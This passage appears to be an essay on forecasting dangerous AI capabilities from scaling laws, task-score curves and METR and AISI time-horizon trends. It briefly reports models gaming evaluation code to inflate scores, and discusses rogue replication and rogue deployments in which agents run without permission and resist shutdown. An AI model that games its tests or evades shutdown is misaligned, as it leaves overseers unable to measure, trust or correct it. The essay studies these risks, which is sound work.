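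The general knowledge concerns the shape of the curve more than its constants. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted the standard formula to models trained on C4, a collection of web text, and got a value for B of about 1,490, compared with 2,085 for the Chinchilla data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted it to models that gradually fill in a whole passage instead of adding one token at a time. The exponents were similar to those of ordinary language models, but the best amount of data for a given budget was 2.2 to 6.7 times as large. If Larkfield builds Kestrel, it can reasonably expect a curve of the familiar shape, but it will have to train small versions of Kestrel to find the constants.

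In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) tries to explain why the laws remain usable as technology changes. Lu argues that "compute" in a scaling law stands for the logical work of training and leaves out many details of how machines carry it out. If so, Larkfield could switch to another kind of chip without fitting a new law. This explains why some changes don't affect the curve, but not why the curve is a power law.

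Theorists explain these scaling laws by looking at the structure of the data. One theory, as summarized by IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, starts from the observation that patterns in natural data vary greatly in importance, which declines as a power law. A large model captures more of the patterns than a small one, and the loss follows a power law too because it comes from the patterns the model misses. The theory also implies that model size and the amount of training data should grow in proportion, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues.

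The mathematics is simplest for the size term. Li and Maddison use a model in which the nth most important pattern adds P/n^p to the loss until the network learns it, and a network with N parameters can learn the first N patterns. The loss from the patterns it can't learn is

P/(N + 1)^p + P/(N + 2)^p + … ≈ [P/(p − 1)] / N^(p−1).

This is the A/N^α term of the scaling law, with α = p − 1. To get an exponent of 0.35, the importance of the patterns must decline with p = 1.35. A similar argument gives the data term. Li and Maddison also show that the usual formula omits the noise from training on small batches of text. The theory therefore gives a condition under which the standard law should become less accurate, and they used the theory to build the formula that extrapolated better.

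This kind of explanation could turn a fitted curve into a licensing fact. Chemists' knowledge of atoms covers exceptions such as sulphur as well as the rule. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, think a theory of scaling should do the same by explaining exactly when performance is unpredictable. They are concerned with models' scores on tasks, which are often much less regular than loss, but it is just as reasonable to expect this of a theory of loss.

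The theory does not yet meet it. It describes simplified mathematical systems, not the networks that companies train, and it replaces Larkfield's question with another, which is whether the importance of patterns in text keeps declining at the same rate beyond those that Heron 1 has learned. Suppose every pattern beyond that point matters twice as much as the power law implies. Heron 1 and all the smaller models have learned none of these patterns, so each has the same extra loss, about 0.05 with the re-estimated constants. A fitting program would include this extra loss in E, and the curve would still match every model Larkfield has trained.

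Heron 2 would then learn some of the neglected patterns. Counting only the size term, Larkfield had predicted that the loss would fall by 0.032. It would fall by about 0.016 more than that, making the improvement 50% larger than predicted. This applies Roberts's recipe for a rival theory to text. In principle, Larkfield could tell the two hypotheses apart without training Heron 2, because they imply different values for the loss of a perfect predictor. It would need an estimate of that loss that was independent of the fitted curve and accurate to better than 0.05. The curve can't provide one, because even the standard error of about 0.03 that Besiroglu and colleagues give for E assumes that the power law continues.

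## From predicted loss to predicted abilities

Larkfield's danger threshold is a number of successful break-ins, so besides an accurate forecast of Heron 2's training loss, the company needs a second auxiliary hypothesis, one that connects loss with skill at break-ins.

### A forecast in two steps

Forecasters often fit two curves. A scaling law converts compute into loss, and an S-shaped curve then converts loss into a score on a task:

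score = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Here L is the loss, b is the score a model would get by guessing, and a is the most it can gain above that. L₀ is the loss at which the model has made half of that gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. For break-ins, Larkfield can set b to 0 and a to 1.

Suppose again that the model before Heron 1 scored 2 per cent on the break-ins and Heron 1 scored 10 per cent. The re-estimated loss formula gives losses of 1.960 and 1.912 for these two models and 1.880 for Heron 2. An S-shaped curve through the two scores has a k of about 35 and predicts that Heron 2 will score 25 per cent, half the threshold.

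Both steps can go wrong. The loss might come out 1 per cent lower than forecast, and the forecast of loss would still count as accurate. Heron 1's score is also a rough measurement, because a model with a true success rate of 15 per cent would get 4 or fewer successes in 40 about a quarter of the time. If 15 per cent is Heron 1's true rate, the curve is steeper than Larkfield thinks.

| Heron 2's loss | Score if Heron 1's true rate is 10 per cent | Score if it is 15 per cent |
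|---|---|---|
| 1.899 (1 per cent above forecast) | 15 per cent | 24 per cent |
| 1.880 (as forecast) | 25 per cent | 42 per cent |
| 1.861 (1 per cent below forecast) | 40 per cent | 63 per cent |

Neither error alone takes Heron 2 over the 50 per cent threshold, but the two together do. If that happened, Larkfield would face Duhem's problem again, because it could not tell from the score alone which step had failed.

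An error in predicted loss, like a gain in capability, changes the score most when the score is near 50 per cent. With a k of 35, a fall of 0.01 in loss raises a score of 2 per cent by less than one percentage point and a score of 50 per cent by almost nine. A developer could therefore forecast its weak models' scores accurately for years and still make large errors once its models approach a threshold.

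### Why scores are less regular than loss

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which predictability disappears, using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. To score accuracy, testers take the probability a model gives to the correct answer, compare it with the probabilities of the other options, and count the question as correct if the correct answer has the highest probability.

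On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the correct answer's probability rose regularly with compute. The correlation between the two was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions. When the researchers divided the correct answer's probability by the total probability of the answer options, only about 40 per cent of the questions had a correlation that high. Scoring each question as right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern.

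Accuracy is hard to predict from loss because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.3, but raises that of one wrong answer from 0.1 to 0.35. Its loss on the right answer improves, but it now gets the question wrong. To predict accuracy, forecasters would also have to predict how probability moves among the wrong answers, which a scaling law for loss does not cover. A similar problem probably applies to break-ins, although they are not multiple-choice questions, because a model can get better at predicting the right command while becoming even more likely to choose a plausible one that triggers an alarm.

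### Two scaling hypotheses

*Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) distinguishes two claims that people often treat as one. The *weak scaling hypothesis* holds that a model's loss on new data falls as a power law of compute. The *strong scaling hypothesis* holds that new cognitive abilities emerge unexpectedly as the loss falls.

The weak hypothesis is falsifiable, because the loss could stop falling or follow some other curve. But Rushing and Gomez-Lavin call it uninteresting, since few people would care about the loss if it had no connection with what models can do. The strong hypothesis is about abilities, but it does not specify which ones will appear or when. If a larger model gains no new ability, a defender can always expect one from the next model. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin conclude that the strong hypothesis is not falsifiable in its present form.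 They ask researchers to name the exact abilities in advance and preregister their predictions.

Researchers who connect the two hypotheses usually argue that a model can predict new text well only by compressing the regularities behind it, and that this amounts to building a model of the world. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin grant that there is some evidence for this, such as a network trained on Othello moves that formed an internal representation of the board. But they point out that few people have studied how a network's complexity changes during training, so the general argument remains largely untested.

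They also doubt that the tests measure the right things. People's scores on different reasoning tests correlate, which is a reason to think that the tests measure a common ability. Language models' scores lack this pattern, so a high IQ score for a model may not mean what it would for a person. Similarly, Larkfield could forecast Heron 2's score on 40 simulated break-ins perfectly and still misjudge how it would do against a real company's network.

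Calling the weak hypothesis "uninteresting" seems too harsh, because it would matter a great deal if someone established the step from loss to abilities. But the argument does show which half of Larkfield's forecast lacks support, and it suggests how to word a replacement. "Heron 2 will succeed in fewer than 20 of these 40 break-ins" specifies an ability, a score and a model, so a test could refute it. "Heron 2 will have no dangerous new abilities" is much harder to test, because testers can look only for abilities that somebody has thought of.

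### Whether abilities appear suddenly

The strong hypothesis gets much of its appeal from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. For example, the scores of GPT-3 models on three-digit addition and subtraction stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations.

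One of their cases is a failed successor claim. In a test called Word in Context, a model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model, trained with about 3 × 10²³ operations, did no better than chance when given a single worked example. Its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be the cause, and proposed a different kind of model. Google's PaLM later beat chance at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations without that change. It would have been wrong to infer from GPT-3 that larger models of the same general design would fail, since PaLM succeeded with about eight times the compute. Larkfield plans a larger increase than that for Heron 2.

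Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that researchers create such jumps through their choice of metric. If a task requires n steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability pⁿ. Suppose a break-in takes 20 commands, all of which must be right. If three successive models get 82, 89 and 96 per cent of their commands right, they complete 2, 10 and 44 per cent of the break-ins. Accuracy on single commands rises by 7 percentage points each time, while the completion rate rises by 8 points and then by 34.

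Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic problems. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring the whole answer to be right, the GPT-3 models improved smoothly with size. When they used many more test problems, even the small models scored slightly above zero. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, both of which score each answer as either right or wrong.

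The all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for safety, because an intruder either gets into a network or doesn't, and that score can still rise from 10 to 44 per cent in a single generation. This result can help Larkfield forecast such a rise if it has recorded the success rate for single commands, but not if it has recorded only completed break-ins.

Later work found jumps that remain when the metric is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two broad tests of knowledge during training. Performance was no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain value, and then it improved. The same pattern appeared with continuous measures such as the probability of the correct answer.

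Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation that differs from both sides of the earlier debate in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained hundreds of copies of small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. The copies differed only in their *random seed*, which sets a network's starting weights and other chance features of its training. At many sizes, the copies fell into two clusters, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful copies mostly rose gradually as the networks grew. A researcher who trained only one network at each size could see a smooth curve or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds.

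The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. They also appeared when the researchers took 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, reset the last layer of each, and trained the copies further. With one mixture of training data, some copies never learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format, while others scored at least the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model three times as large learned the format every time.

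Nobody has repeated this with models as large as Heron 1, because training dozens of them would cost too much. If the same thing happens at that scale, Heron 1's low score could be due to an unlucky seed. Suppose 30 per cent of runs with Heron 1's design and data would produce a model that is good at break-ins. There would be a 70 per cent chance of not getting such a model from a single run, and a 17 per cent chance of not getting one from five runs. Larkfield would then need to forecast both how likely the ability is to appear and how strong it will be if it does.

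The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* discusses these experiments alongside an analysis of more than 5,700 models from public leaderboards that supports the term "gradual emergent abilities". The debate is therefore no longer just about whether jumps are real or artefacts. Some jumps disappear under a better metric and others do not, so Larkfield has to find out which kind its task might produce.

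### How often scores follow a simple curve

Lourie and colleagues examined how often task performance scales regularly with loss. For 46 tasks from an earlier study of this relation, they checked whether performance followed a nearly straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. It did for 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, performance worsened with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, varied too much to fit, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

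Minor choices also changed the trends. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the two groups followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4. When loss was measured on computer code, the models trained on C4 seemed to do much better for a given loss. On a test of conversational question answering, the same switch changed which training data looked better.

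The researchers then compared the trends on ten tasks that two separate projects had used, and three clearly differed. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one project and followed a clean curve in the other, where the questions had a different number of possible answers. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one project only because that project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

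The 39 per cent comes from one project's models and mostly from standard benchmarks, so Larkfield should not treat it as the probability that break-ins scale regularly. Lourie and colleagues also allow that better methods might make more tasks predictable. But they have shown that a developer can't assume a regular curve, and that a curve found in someone else's experiments may not hold in its own.

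Some of the irregularity comes from changes in training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* adopts the view that models with equal loss have roughly equal abilities, whatever their size or architecture, as long as they learned from the same data. Its own small models fitted this pattern on several tasks. Even when the data is the same, comparing losses helps show which of two models is better, but not what either will be able to do at a loss no model has reached. If Larkfield adds more computer code to Heron 2's training data, it can no longer rely on loss even to compare Heron 2 with models trained on the earlier data.

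The best evidence that scores can be predictable comes from an experiment that kept such things fixed. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. With the same recipe, the same mixture of data and a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, accuracy on twelve benchmarks closely followed a simple law that leaves out the loss altogether:

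−ln(score) = A/C^α.

C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, the researchers first rescaled the scores so that random guessing scores zero.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the direct law to models trained with at most 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as many. The average error was about 2 percentage points, and the largest for any benchmark was 5.6 points, on school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct law had an average error of 1.5 points, while two versions of the two-step method had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points. The two-step curves often fitted the smaller models better but predicted the larger ones less accurately. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to the second curve amplifying any error in the first. They also note that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average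 success on a set of programming problems from models trained with a thousandth of its compute.

These results contradict any general claim that abilities are unpredictable. They fit the finding that trends change with the set-up, since Krajewski and colleagues held the set-up constant. When they trained on web text alone, scores on code and mathematics fell to the level of guessing. They tested only pretrained models and did not calculate how uncertain each prediction was.

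If Larkfield puts its two scores into this law, it gets 26 per cent for Heron 2, almost the same as the two-step forecast. The agreement means little because both curves pass through the same two points. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted the law only to models that scored at least 5 points above guessing, since lower scores were too noisy. Under that rule, Larkfield would have to discard its 2 per cent score, and one score can't determine a curve. Developers often want to forecast a dangerous ability while their models still have hardly any of it, and at that stage they have too few usable scores to fit the law.

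### Larger models and later models

A forecast for Heron 2 has to extrapolate to a larger model that Larkfield will make later, with newer methods. Studies of task scores differ in how much of this extrapolation they test.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) used checkpoints from the first 80,000 steps of a training run to predict accuracy after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far. On HellaSwag, every curve fitted the early checkpoints well, but the curve based on loss predicted a score 9.4 points too high, while one based on a measure designed for the task was off by 0.3 points. On a test of social reasoning, however, the loss-based forecast was slightly better.

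In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed formula with a small neural network that learns from other models' training histories. They trained it on 144 runs, with scores on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network receives the scores from the first 20 per cent of training and the probabilities the model gives to individual tokens, then predicts the remaining scores. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped curves based on loss, even though the curves had the advantage of being given the true future loss. Most of the improvement came from using past scores and a more flexible method, and about a tenth came from the token probabilities.

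Some of the new runs involved much larger models than those the predictor had learned from, with up to 12 billion parameters instead of 1 billion, and others used a different architecture. The S-shaped curves' errors on these unfamiliar families were around four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. The learned predictor did better, but it was given the first fifth of each run. Larkfield could therefore use such a method to decide whether to stop Heron 2's training early, but not whether to begin it. Hu and colleagues also considered only classification tasks, in which a model chooses among given answers, and break-ins are very different from such tasks.

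Post-training adds another step to extrapolate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a joint law for pretraining and reinforcement learning to models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters. To test the law, the researchers refitted it without the models of one size and predicted the missing results. When they extrapolate to models with 1 or 2 billion parameters, they expect at least as much error as they found for the largest size. This is a sensible rule for Larkfield too, since a forecast for Heron 2 is unlikely to be more accurate than the same method's forecast for Heron 1.

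In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected data on about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly evaluated models, all after post-training. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98 per cent of the models should score below at any given amount of pretraining compute. To test the curve's predictions, they fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models released in the next.

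On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On a set of hard mathematics problems, later models kept exceeding the old curve. In a further statistical model that includes the date, the estimated upper level on these problems for AI models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 per cent at the beginning of the data to 94 per cent at the end. A developer who had relied on model size to cap this ability would have been badly wrong, even if no one had trained a larger model.

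Zhang and colleagues checked the curves only where the earlier and later models overlapped in compute, to avoid extrapolation. Their main test therefore covers later models but not larger ones.

| Study | What the researchers used | What they predicted | How far the test went beyond the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues | Existing models' losses and scores | Nothing new; they classified the curves | Not beyond it |
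| Krajewski and colleagues | Scores of smaller models | Scores of larger models | Up to 6.7 times the compute, same recipe |
| *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* | Early checkpoints | Scores late in training | About 18 times as many steps |
| Hu and colleagues | Other runs and the first fifth of the new one | Scores in the rest of the new run | Larger models and new families, once training had begun |
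| Zhang and colleagues | Models from one period | Upper range of scores in the next period | Later models, same range of compute |

None of these tests matches Larkfield's case, in which a forecaster has to predict the score of a larger, later, post-trained model before its training starts.

### Average errors and worst cases

A developer choosing between two designs can accept forecasts that are right on average. A safety claim is about one model and one ability, and an error matters only if the forecast is too low. A method that predicts scores on 66 tasks with an average error of 2 points could have missed every task by about 2 points, or 65 of them by 1 point and the last by 67. Hu and colleagues' results are far less extreme, but their errors still ranged from 0.5 points on HellaSwag to 5.3 on BoolQ.

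Heron 2 would reach the threshold only if Larkfield's forecast of 25 per cent were at least 25 points too low. A method with an average error of 2 points can miss by 25 or more on at most 8 per cent of tasks, since otherwise its average error would be higher. A miss rate of up to 8 per cent is too high when the danger is serious, and the limit applies to break-ins only if they are no harder to predict than the tasks used to calculate the average.

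Ranges help, but they are designed to leave out the extremes. Hu and colleagues' predictor also gives a range that should contain 80 per cent of the true scores, and it contained 77.6 per cent, which is good calibration. But if half of the misses lie above the range, about one score in nine exceeds its upper end, and the range does not show by how much. If the misses were also independent, a developer tracking ten dangerous abilities would have an almost 70 per cent chance that at least one would score above its range.

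Zhang and colleagues deliberately leave out the top 2 per cent of models. The best score at a given level of compute depends heavily on how many models have been made, and a single freak result can determine it. In one case, a variant of a 1-billion-parameter model scored 48 per cent on the hard mathematics problems, while the next best variant of the same model scored 8 per cent. Test questions in the training data could produce such a score, though Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause. Leaving out these models makes sense for a developer who wants to know what score to expect reliably from a given budget, but a regulator looking for a limit that no model will exceed needs the omitted data.

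An error statistician would ask how often the forecasting method misses by 25 points or more. To show with a severity of 0.95 that this happens less than 5 per cent of the time, Larkfield would again need 59 results, here 59 comparable forecasts with no miss that large. Forecasting 59 different tasks for one model wouldn't be enough. If Heron 2's loss is lower than predicted, its scores on many tasks will probably all be higher than predicted, so the 59 results would count as far fewer than 59 independent tests.

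## Time trends used to bound the abilities of future models

Forecasters can also extrapolate from dates, without using loss or compute. If the best models have improved at a steady rate for years, that rate suggests what next spring's models will be able to do, even if nobody knows how large they will be or how their developers will train them. In November 2025, METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, used this method to conclude that the models OpenAI developed over the next six months would pose little risk of two particular kinds, provided that existing trends held. METR published a figure, a date and its reasoning, so the forecast can be compared with what happened.

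### Measuring ability by the length of tasks

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents, which are models equipped with tools and able to act over many steps, then attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50 per cent *time horizon* is the length of task at which it has an even chance of success. METR finds it by fitting a curve of the form

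P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. This is the capability formula from educational testing, with the logarithm of a task's length as its difficulty.

A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them, and agents usually finish much faster. It is also not a strict limit on what a model can do. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

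Between 2019 and early 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months. Among the more recent models, the doubling time appeared to be closer to four months.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the sample of people METR timed was too small and too biased. The first objection matters less when the aim is an upper bound. Tidy, automatically scored tasks tend to make models look more capable than they are in ordinary work, so a bound based on them is more likely to be too high than too low, which is the safer error. The poor sample is more worrying because it could make the horizons either too long or too short.

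### The forecast for OpenAI's next models

METR's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* (2025) estimates that the model, which OpenAI released that November, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes. This estimate was between the predictions of the seven-month and four-month trends, so METR judged that the model was on trend and extrapolated from it in three steps.

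First, its researchers used a *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the existing data and redoing the calculation on each sample. Each sample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's past models and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Next, they dated the model 60 days before its release, because OpenAI might already have been using an equally capable model internally. Finally, they projected each sample forward and took the 97.5th percentile, the value that only 2.5 per cent of the projections exceeded. For April 2026, this value was 13 hours 25 minutes.

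Different starting points and growth rates can lead to that figure. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's true horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, the horizon of OpenAI's models would have to double about every three months to reach 13 hours 25 minutes by mid-April. If the true horizon was 5 hours 50 minutes, the top of the interval, doubling slightly faster than every six months would be enough.

METR expected most other ways of extrapolating to give an upper bound below 20 hours, so it then asked what a model with a 20-hour horizon could do. It considered two dangers. One was that AI would make AI researchers more than ten times as fast. The other was *rogue replication*, in which an AI system acquires the resources it needs to run independently of people and keeps them when people try to shut it down. METR judged both unlikely for models with horizons below 20 hours, because agents would still fail often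 and would do worse in real settings than on benchmarks. It noted that agents able to solve hour-long coding problems had also made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

This last step depends on the gap between benchmarks and real work, because a horizon below 20 hours is not very reassuring by itself. If a model had a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, and its chance of success fell with task length roughly as METR expected, it would complete a 20-hour task about 40 per cent of the time. With three independent attempts, it would succeed at least once almost 80 per cent of the time. Repeated attempts would help less if, like GPT-5, the model always failed at some tasks.

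METR's forecast also excluded exceptional algorithmic breakthroughs and unusually large increases in compute, either of which could cause a *trend break*, meaning a new model that departs from the trend by more than the stated uncertainty allows. METR relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had not suppressed the model's relevant abilities, that it had shared any methods known to improve performance drastically, and that the abilities METR measured were in line with the growth in training compute. METR assumed these assurances were true and did not verify them independently. OpenAI also supplied confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour figure.

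In one respect, the forecast was easier to test than METR's previous one. In its report on GPT-5, METR had judged that "incremental" development was unlikely to be dangerous, and defined this as an improvement no greater than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5. A much larger improvement would not have counted as incremental, so it could not have refuted the claim. METR recognised the risk of circularity and used a period of six months instead.

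### What OpenAI and Anthropic released next

The next OpenAI models that METR measured stayed below the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which it says is twice the figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. METR added GPT-5.4 in April. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (Smith), an AI-generated news article, reports a horizon of 5.7 hours for that model under METR's standard scoring, or 13 hours if successes it got by exploiting the test also count.

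| Model | Developer | METR's estimate published | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | OpenAI | November 2025 | 2.7 hours (1.3 to 5.8) |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | February 2026 | About 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | February 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 5.7 hours, or 13 if exploits count |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Anthropic | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
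| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | June 2026 | 11 hours (5 to 40), or over 270 if exploits count |

Simple extrapolation would have done well here. Five months of growth from 2 hours 42 minutes gives 4.4 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months and 6.4 hours if it doubles every four. GPT-5.4's horizon of 5.7 hours is between the two. But OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and when METR updated its list in May, it had no time horizon for that model. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5 on cyber tasks and found it well above the earlier trend. So the comparison leaves out the OpenAI model that was perhaps most likely to exceed METR's bound.

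Claude Mythos Preview exceeded 13 hours 25 minutes. The forecast covered only OpenAI, so this doesn't refute it, but anyone who treated the figure as a limit for the whole industry would have been wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic use similar methods and hardware, so a jump at one is a reason to expect a jump at the other.

A change in the tasks complicates the comparison. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon was 55 per cent longer and Claude Opus 4.5's was 11 per cent longer, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 was 57 per cent shorter. Raising the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes by the same proportions as the horizons of the two recent models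 gives roughly 15 to 21 hours. Claude Mythos Preview may therefore not have exceeded an equivalent bound.

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the new suite, because it contains too few tasks that the best models can't do. On the old suite, METR had combined the best result any agent achieved on each task, and even this composite had a time horizon of only about 10 hours. These measurements could show that a model's horizon was well below 20 hours, but they couldn't reliably show how far above 20 hours a better model's horizon was.

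### Whether the conclusion about risk held

METR's conclusion about danger could be right even if its bound on time horizons was wrong, or the reverse. One of METR's more specific predictions was that on-trend agents would probably have a less than even chance of completing tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours. Its first example of such a task was rebuilding a Flash game by interacting with it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, states that agents could already recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, including some that would take people weeks. METR does not give a success rate or name the developers, so the report doesn't clearly refute the prediction, but 20 hours was evidently no longer a natural limit for work of this kind.

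The broader conclusion held up better. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's summary in the *Progress Report*, these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. Rogue replication is a different danger, but an agent that can't withstand its own developer's efforts to stop it is unlikely to survive on its own. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

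Evidence from real research work also supports METR's view that benchmarks overstate practical ability. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. These rates are far lower than the benchmark horizons would suggest. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do, and that the exaggeration is growing.

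Naam's point helps METR's argument about OpenAI, since an overestimate of a model's ability still works as an upper bound. But the gap may not last, because developers have a strong incentive to close it. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is above METR's tenfold danger level, but people can misjudge their own productivity, and the same investigation found that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before.

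### A trend break that outsiders could not see

An investigation METR published in November 2026 bears on the assumption that trends would hold. The Indian Express reports that scores for Anthropic's models on a broad index of abilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research.

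If those dates are right, the trend at Anthropic had begun to change a month before METR published its forecast for OpenAI. People outside Anthropic could not have known this. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress. The sustained acceleration became visible only with the addition of three unreleased models. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most convincing about the cause of the acceleration, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

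OpenAI's trend seems to have changed less. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's progress since August 2025 as 16.4 points a year on its own version of a similar index. The research group Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. The two figures cover different periods and models, but even if compared directly, they suggest an acceleration of only 17 per cent.

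### Cyber trends and the check that missed a break

New models have twice outpaced the trend estimated by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, a stricter standard than METR's 50 per cent. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not yet tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

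The first two estimates differ widely. A horizon that doubles every eight months grows 2.8-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9-fold.

Before Mythos Preview appeared, the trend had looked stable. AISI refitted it several times, leaving out a different model each time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is a good check on whether a single unusual result produced the fast trend, because leaving that result out would have lengthened the doubling time noticeably.

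But the check could not have revealed a coming break in the trend. Suppose eight successive models lie exactly on a line that doubles every 4.7 months. If you leave out any one of them, the other seven still give a doubling time of 4.7 months, whether the ninth model will be on the line or ten times above it. On Mayo's account, the stable result is therefore no evidence that the next model will follow the trend.

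Agreement with another organisation's trend has the same weakness. AISI calculated from METR's data that time horizons on software tasks had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own figure for cyber tasks. But both trends come from largely the same models in the same period, so their agreement can't show whether future models will depart from the trend.

A better check would hold out the latest models, as researchers have done with scaling laws. Something close to this has happened twice with AISI's estimates, and both times the later models improved faster than the earlier trend. Looking for a change in the refitted doubling time is less sensitive, because one new model has little effect on a line fitted to many old ones. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's data, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 months.

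Nobody knows how large the break in cyber ability was, because only six of AISI's tasks take eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models, and without the limit success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes the trend unsuitable as an upper bound, since an attacker can use more tokens. Recent models also gain the most from extra tokens, so their real abilities have probably grown faster than the published trend.

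The institute warns readers that the curve is neither a prediction nor a law. METR did use its trend to forecast, so its claim is the more useful one to judge.

### How each account would judge METR's claim

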